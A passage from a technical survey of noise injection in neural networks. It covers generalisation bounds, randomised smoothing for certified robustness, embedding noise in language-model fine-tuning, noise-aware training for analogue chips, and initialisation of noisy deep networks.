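The guarantee also applies only to the compressed network, which agrees closely with the original on the training data but could differ from it on new data. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bound to the original network.

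### Does stability carry over to new data?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, prove that stability to weight noise on the training data implies stability on most new data. They check several conditions on the training examples, such as small Jacobians between layers and pre-activations that are not too close to zero. They then extend these conditions to new inputs one layer at a time, working upwards. If the lower layers meet the conditions on most new inputs, small weight noise hardly disturbs the next layer, which lets them extend that layer's conditions to new inputs. This gives a bound for the original noise-free network that avoids the product of spectral norms.

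However, the bound depends on the smallest pre-activation anywhere in the training data. Tiny noise can switch a ReLU unit with a pre-activation of 0.001 on or off, and the proof requires that no unit switches. In small networks trained on MNIST, the bound grew with depth D as 1.57^D, compared with 2.15^D for earlier bounds. But it started orders of magnitude higher, so it was smaller than the earlier bounds only in very deep networks, such as those with 28 layers. Ignoring the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations would make the bound far smaller, but it would no longer be valid.

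Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate the exact cost of removing the noise. If G is the loss at the mean weights minus the average noisy loss, the extra term is

G on new data − G on the training data

The noise can therefore change the loss a lot without weakening the bound, as long as it changes the loss equally on the training data and new data. For small noise, by the trace formula for weight noise, the extra term is about ½σ² times the amount by which the Hessian trace on the training data exceeds the trace on new data. With σ = 0.01 and traces of 1,000 and 900, the extra term is only about 0.005.

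Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound this term using the network's first and second derivatives, and their bound shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The theory requires a smooth loss and a smooth network, so it does not directly cover the error rate of a ReLU network.

### A bound without weight noise

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, avoid the transfer problem by never adding noise. They train the main network on all the data and five more networks that each leave out a different fifth. For each image in the missing fifth, a simple classifier finds the training images with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer and takes a majority vote of their labels. The bound adds three error rates, with allowances for sampling error:

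- how often the simple classifier is wrong
- how often it disagrees with the network trained without that fifth
- how often that network disagrees with the main one on unlabelled images

The method guarantees an error of at most 12.4% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 8 percentage points above the measured test error.

This is much better than the weight-noise bounds, but it relies on held-out data. Testing each of the five networks directly on its missing fifth would give a bound at least as tight, because the sum of the first two error rates is never less than that network's own error rate. The decomposition is more useful for showing where a network's errors come from. Göring and colleagues also found that weight noise disturbs the final linear layer much more than the representation below it, which may help explain why weight-noise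 bounds are loose.

### Randomised smoothing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, protect against such changes by adding Gaussian noise to the input at test time. They build a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often assigns to x + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

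Let p_A be the probability of the most common class, A, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x, where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.32. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a change of that size could alter one pixel by about a third of its range, or 100 pixels by about 3% each.

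To see where the formula comes from, take two classes and shift the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. For a given p_A, the worst possible f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving. The original input is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the boundary, and A remains the more likely class until the shift covers that distance. With more classes, the shift can also raise the runner-up's probability. In the worst case the two classes tie when

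Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |δ|/σ

and solving for |δ| gives R. No larger radius is possible without knowing more about f than these probabilities.

### The certificate does not cover the underlying network

The theorem holds for any f, so it doesn't guarantee what f itself predicts at x. With p_A = 0.9, f gives another class to as many as 10% of the noisy copies, and it could also give another class to x itself.

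A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves it a distance of about 14. The probabilities in the formula therefore depend almost entirely on inputs far outside the certified radius of 0.32, and the network could have adversarial examples throughout the region within that radius without noticeably affecting p_A. The guarantee does hold for a noise-free linear classifier with two classes, because f and g are then identical and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

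One therefore has to use g to benefit from the certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise describes smoothing as replacing the deterministic classifier with a noise-averaged one.

### The cost of smoothing and later improvements

Computing g exactly is impossible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Sampling also limits the radius they can certify. With σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is about 0.95, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, and a million copies would raise it only to about 1.09.

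Prediction without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, g abstained on 1%.

Cohen and colleagues trained f on inputs with the same level of Gaussian noise, since ordinary training does not prepare a network for such noisy images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best noise level for each radius gave:

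| Radius | Correct without attack | Correct and certified | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. At the time, no other method could certify networks on full-size ImageNet images.

Later work improved the networks and the procedure rather than the formula, which was already optimal for the information it uses. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that Salman and colleagues obtained the same radius in 2019 by proving a limit on how fast the smoothed probabilities can change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes larger radii from training on adversarial examples, methods for tuning σ, and noise whose variance differs by direction. It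 also mentions several negative results for smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling in randomized smoothing with calculations on a low-dimensional distribution of class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this gave stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, and without training on noisy inputs. On two small, low-power computers, it was up to 494 times faster.

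## Where does noise injection help in practice, and how is the noise chosen?

Noise injection helps most when the trained network must tolerate noise or corruption, for example when it runs on imprecise hardware. On clean images, recent experiments with well-regularised networks found gains of less than one percentage point. Language models fine-tuned with noise write answers that judges prefer, but they score about the same on standard tests of knowledge.

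### Multiplicative noise on images

In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with multiplicative Gaussian noise on the inputs and tested them without noise. The first had one hidden layer of 4,096 units and already used dropout at a rate of 0.2 and random cropping and flipping of the images. Its accuracy was highest at about σ = 0.2, then fell steadily to 49.88% at σ = 1.8. At that noise level, about 29% of the random factors are negative and flip the sign of the pixel values they multiply.

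The second was a convolutional network with batch normalisation, weight decay and dropout rates of up to 0.5. Noise with σ = 0.2 left its accuracy at the baseline of about 71%, and stronger noise lowered it. The network may already have had enough regularisation. But the two networks also differ in architecture, and Kolomyaki and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. The much larger gain from per-example weight noise on CIFAR-100 came in a very weak network.

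The noise also made it harder to tell which images a network had trained on. Kolomyaki and colleagues measured this with an attack that tries to distinguish training images from new ones, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After 120 epochs, the attack scored 0.782 without noise, 0.692 at σ = 0.5 and 0.543 at σ = 1.8. Reducing the attack to near chance therefore required about the same noise level that had cut the first network's accuracy to 50%.

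### Switching the noise on and off

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternated five epochs on clean images with one on noisy images. They tried additive Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixel values with the minimum or maximum. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

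The table gives test errors averaged over five runs. The corrupted images have defects such as blur or snow, and the figures exclude noise corruptions. The last column is for ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's subjects.

| Network | Noise in training | Clean | Corrupted | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | None | 25.7 ± 0.3% | 47.1 ± 0.4% | – |
| | Gaussian | 24.9 ± 0.3% | 43.2 ± 0.3% | – |
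| | Impulse | 24.8 ± 0.4% | 43.8 ± 0.3% | – |
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.8 ± 0.1% | 88.1 ± 0.2% | 63.2 ± 0.2% |
| | Gaussian | 25.5 ± 0.2% | 87.2 ± 0.1% | 62.4 ± 0.1% |
| | Impulse | 25.1 ± 0.2% | 86.2 ± 0.1% | 61.8 ± 0.1% |
| Vision transformer | None | 20.1 ± 0.3% | 67.2 ± 0.3% | 55.9 ± 0.3% |
| | Gaussian | 19.5 ± 0.2% | 64.3 ± 0.2% | 53.8 ± 0.2% |
| | Impulse | 20.0 ± 0.2% | 65.7 ± 0.4% | 54.7 ± 0.3% |

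The gains on corrupted images are well outside the uncertainty. The individual gains from Gaussian noise on clean images are not, but they are fairly consistent. Wiemann and colleagues also added the noise to four other training methods, making 15 comparisons in all across the three networks. Gaussian noise lowered the clean error in 13 of them, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The clearest failure was with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image. On the ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to Cutout raised the clean error by 0.1 points and the ImageNet-R error by 0.9.

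The experiments give less support to the on-off schedule itself. Interleaving beat constant noise and several other schedules, but the comparison used impulse noise on 65% of pixel values. Constant noise that strong would be expected to do harm, so weaker constant noise might have done as well as interleaving.

Gaussian noise penalises the Jacobian as well as curvature. Wiemann and colleagues argue that impulse noise penalises the Jacobian while Gaussian noise penalises curvature, but this distinction is misleading. Their Gaussian penalty is the trace of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the inputs, and for squared error that trace contains Bishop's slope penalty, which is a penalty on the Jacobian.

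### Noise on word embeddings

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is a natural place to add noise. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, did this while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. Their noise was uniform rather than Gaussian. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, they drew every entry between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by

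α/√(Ld)

Each entry then has variance α²/(3Ld). There are Ld entries, so the total noise has a norm of about α/√3, however long the text is. With α = 5 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation per entry is 0.002 for 512 tokens and 0.006 for 50, so each token gets more noise in a shorter text.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with and without noise on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of an older model, text-davinci-003. The fine-tuned model won 29.8% of comparisons without noise and 64.7% with it. On three other instruction sets, the gains were 8 to 9 points. Scores on standard multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

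Longer answers explain part of this. Training on Alpaca with noise nearly tripled the average answer length, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. In a similar experiment with LLaMA-1, asking the model trained without noise for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%. Forcing its answers to be about as long as those of the noise-trained model gave a win rate of only 38.6%, compared with 62.0% for the noise-trained model, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

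GPT-4's ratings may also exaggerate the benefit. When GPT-4 compared the two LLaMA-2 models directly, it rated the noise-trained one better 92.8% of the time. In a smaller comparison, human raters preferred the noise-trained model in 88 cases and the other in 30, or 74.6% of the time excluding 22 draws. The raters were members of the research team, though they saw the answers in random order.

The noise seems to have reduced overfitting to the style of the training answers, since it raised the loss on Alpaca but slightly lowered it on another instruction set, and the model copied less wording from the training answers. Gaussian noise worked nearly as well as uniform noise. With ChatGPT as the judge, Gaussian noise raised the win rate from 48.3% to 60.9%, and uniform noise raised it to 62.6%. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, a version of LoRA for compressed models, where the best of three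 noise levels raised the win rate for LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca from 26.7% to 31.4%.

The noise scale can easily change between implementations. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) applied the method to clinical language models and found that α = 5 worked best among the values tried. But its printed formula uses √(α/(Ld)), which at α = 5 gives less than half as much noise as the original formula.

### Noise that stays on while the model writes

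Fine-tuned language models often give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the answers more varied by training on several different good answers to each prompt. They also added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of special tokens, the markers that structure a prompt, during both training and generation.

The experiments tested two models on story writing, with 30 stories per prompt and NEFTune as a baseline. Two other language models graded quality from 0 to 100. Diversity, also scored out of 100, measures how much the stories for one prompt differ.

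| Training | Qwen2.5-7B diversity | Qwen2.5-7B quality | Llama-3.1-8B diversity | Llama-3.1-8B quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary, noise only when writing | 33.4 | 40.5 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| NEFTune | 31.5 | 45.6 | 30.4 | 46.7 |
| PRISM's varied answers, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| PRISM, noise off when writing | 37.7 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 46.6 |
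| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

NEFTune again improved quality over ordinary fine-tuning, by 1.9 and 5.0 points, but it hardly affected diversity. Most of PRISM's extra diversity came from the varied training answers, since adding the noise raised diversity by just over one point. The noise raised quality more, by 9.2 and 4.5 points. There is no estimate of how much these results vary between training runs.

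Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use the noise to choose its answer. Their training objective discourages this, because the noise is drawn independently of the answer. Suppose a prompt has two equally common answers. A model that ignores the noise and gives each a probability of ½ has an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses the noise to pick one answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 will be wrong half the time, and its average loss is 1.20. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there is an optimum where the model ignores the noise, and attribute the observed behaviour to training that stops before reaching it.

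Another possible explanation for the drop in quality when the noise is off is that the weights have adapted to the noise, as they did in Eckstein and Srinivasan's recurrent networks.

On mathematics and programming problems, the results were closer. With 64 attempts per problem, ordinary fine-tuning solved 3 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. NEFTune solved 6, PRISM solved 7, and PRISM with the noise turned off solved 5. On the 2025 competition, ordinary fine-tuning, NEFTune and PRISM all solved 7. Adding noise to the weights can also make a model's answers vary, as IVON's learned noise did in reinforcement learning.

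### Training for analogue chips

Most processors spend much of their energy moving weights between memory and the circuits that multiply them. An analogue compute-in-memory chip avoids this by storing each weight as the conductance of a device. Applying a voltage to the device produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and joining the wires adds the currents, so the chip computes a whole layer's weighted sums where the weights are stored. But the conductances never exactly match the intended weights, so the network runs with noisy weights.

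Noise-aware training adds simulated hardware noise to the weights at each step. This is ordinary weight-noise injection, except that the noise remains after training. The average noisy loss is therefore the quantity to minimise, and the gap between a noisy network and its noise-free version no longer matters.

In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100. They simulated a chip that stores each weight in eight bits and multiplied every stored bit by a Gaussian factor with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Their own method, ABNAT, also trains the noisy network to match a noise-free copy's outputs and attention patterns, which determine how much each part of an image influences the others. The table gives accuracy with the noise on, using the same σ in training and testing.

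| σ | Ordinary training | Noise-aware training | ABNAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.28 ± 0.37% | 84.98 ± 0.35% | 87.62 ± 0.21% |
| 0.10 | 64.34 ± 1.37% | 79.23 ± 0.51% | 83.95 ± 0.28% |
| 0.15 | 10.06 ± 1.51% | 71.52 ± 0.67% | 78.66 ± 0.48% |
| 0.20 | 2.09 ± 0.61% | 58.86 ± 0.66% | 70.14 ± 0.78% |

At σ = 0.20, noise-aware training raised accuracy from barely above chance to 59%, a far larger gain than any on clean images. The uncertainties come from 30 draws of the test noise and do not cover differences between training runs.

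Noise-aware training reduces accuracy when the hardware is less noisy than expected. At σ = 0.05 it was slightly worse than ordinary training. A network trained at σ = 0.20 reached only 69.59% accuracy without noise, about 17 points below the ordinary network with noise of σ = 0.05. ABNAT raised this to 79.29% but took 83% longer to train than plain noise-aware training.

Language models did much worse. At σ = 0.20, the best methods Yao and colleagues tried left a Pythia model with 160 million parameters at a perplexity of about 1,800 and one with 2.8 billion at about 940, both far too high for useful text. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), work on analogue computing for large language models, including large-scale noise-aware retraining, has covered only models of about one to three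 billion parameters.

How much noise a model can tolerate also depends on the kind of model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that, in measurements with a 16-chip analogue system, diffusion language models, which refine many words over several rounds, tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that generate one word at a time.

### Choosing the position and size

If the network will face a known disturbance, the noise should be added where that disturbance occurs, which is on the weights for an analogue chip and on the inputs for certified robustness by randomised smoothing. If the only aim is to reduce overfitting, no position is best across the experiments, so the options need to be compared on held-out data.

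The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the values the noise is added to. In a ReLU layer with 1,000 inputs, the weights typically start with a standard deviation of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045. Independent weight noise with σ = 0.01 then disturbs each pre-activation by about 22% of its typical size, and with σ = 0.1 the noise is more than twice that size. In a layer with 10,000 inputs, the weights start at about 0.014, so σ = 0.01 disturbs each pre-activation by about 71%. Using the same σ for every layer can therefore disturb some layers much more than others.

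A network can reduce the relative effect of additive noise by amplifying its signals. Making the noise proportional to each weight or activation solves this problem, and adding it just after a normalisation layer also helps. When additive noise is used elsewhere, weight decay limits how far the network can amplify its signals.

Weak multiplicative noise adds little when dropout is already present. The second moments of independent random factors multiply, so combining dropout at a rate of 0.2 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.2 on the same activations gives a factor with variance 1.25 × 1.04 − 1 = 0.30, compared with 0.25 for dropout alone. Raising the dropout rate to 0.23 would give the same variance.

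The best noise level also depends on what the network is for. Wiemann and colleagues rescaled each gradient from noisy images to a fixed multiple, f, of the average gradient size in the last clean epoch. They varied f for the WideResNet with Gaussian noise:

| Size of noisy gradients | Clean error | Error on all corruptions | Error on corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noisy epochs | 25.7% | 52.6% | 47.1% |
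| f = 0.4 | 24.9% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| f = 1 | 25.6% | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| f = 2 | 26.9% | 43.5% | 41.9% |
| No rescaling | 27.6% | 43.1% | 41.8% |

Making the noisy updates stronger continued to lower the error on corrupted images well past the strength at which the error on clean images began to rise. Beyond f = 1, nearly all of the further gain was on images with added noise. Tuning the noise on clean validation images would therefore lead to f = 0.4, but someone who expects noisy cameras would choose a larger f.

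### Changing the noise during training

Murray and Edwards reduced their weight noise as training converged, so the network made its final adjustments with little noise. Interleaving had a similar effect in Wiemann and colleagues' 100-epoch runs, which ended with four clean epochs. Those epochs also gave batch normalisation time to replace the averages it had collected on noisy images.

Choosing how often to run noisy epochs involves the same trade-off as choosing the noise strength. One noisy epoch after every 5 to 10 clean ones worked best for the WideResNet. More frequent noise could lower the error on corrupted images but raise it on clean ones, and very rare noise gave no benefit.

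### Initial weights in deep networks

Noise can also make a deep network hard to train from the start. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, calculated how the size of the signal changes from layer to layer before training. Let the initial weights have variance v/D, where D is the number of inputs to the layer, and let q be the mean squared pre-activation. A ReLU removes half of q on average, and multiplicative noise of variance σ² multiplies the mean square by 1 + σ². In a wide network without biases,

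qₗ = ½v(1 + σ²) qₗ₋₁

The signal keeps its size only if

v = 2/(1 + σ²)

Without noise this gives v = 2, the standard choice for ReLU networks, but Gaussian dropout with α = 1 needs v = 1. Keeping v = 2 would double the signal's mean square at every layer, so it would grow a millionfold in 20 layers and overflow standard 32-bit arithmetic after about 128.

Pretorius and colleagues also predict that gradients shrink by a factor of 1 + σ² per layer during backpropagation, even with the right v. Their backward formula leaves out the noise, which multiplies the gradients as well as the activations. When the noise is included, the same v keeps both stable.

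For additive noise, the corresponding equation is

qₗ = v(½qₗ₋₁ + σ²)

Under additive noise, no choice of v preserves the input signal at its original size. Pretorius and colleagues conclude that no initialisation is stable and that the signal always explodes, which is too strong. With v = 2, q does grow without limit, but only by 2σ² per layer. With v below 2, q settles at a finite value. For v = 1 and σ² = 0.1, that value is 0.2, and the noise alone determines it because the influence of the input's size halves at every layer.

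Even with the right v, multiplicative noise limits the useful depth. Each input receives its own noise, and the differences between inputs fade from layer to layer until all pairs look equally similar. Pretorius and colleagues give a formula for the depth scale over which this happens. In their dropout experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, validation loss became poor beyond about six times that scale. By that rule, a network with α = 1 works up to about 5 layers and one with α = 0.25 up to about 9. The theory covers plain fully connected networks, not those with normalisation or residual connections.

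This limit makes the choice of v less important. Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019), in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, trained more than 12,000 ReLU networks with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, keeping each network shallow enough for its noise level. Over a wide range of initial weight variances, training speed and test accuracy showed no statistically significant difference from those at the theoretically correct variance. Networks did worse only when their initial weights were extremely small or large.
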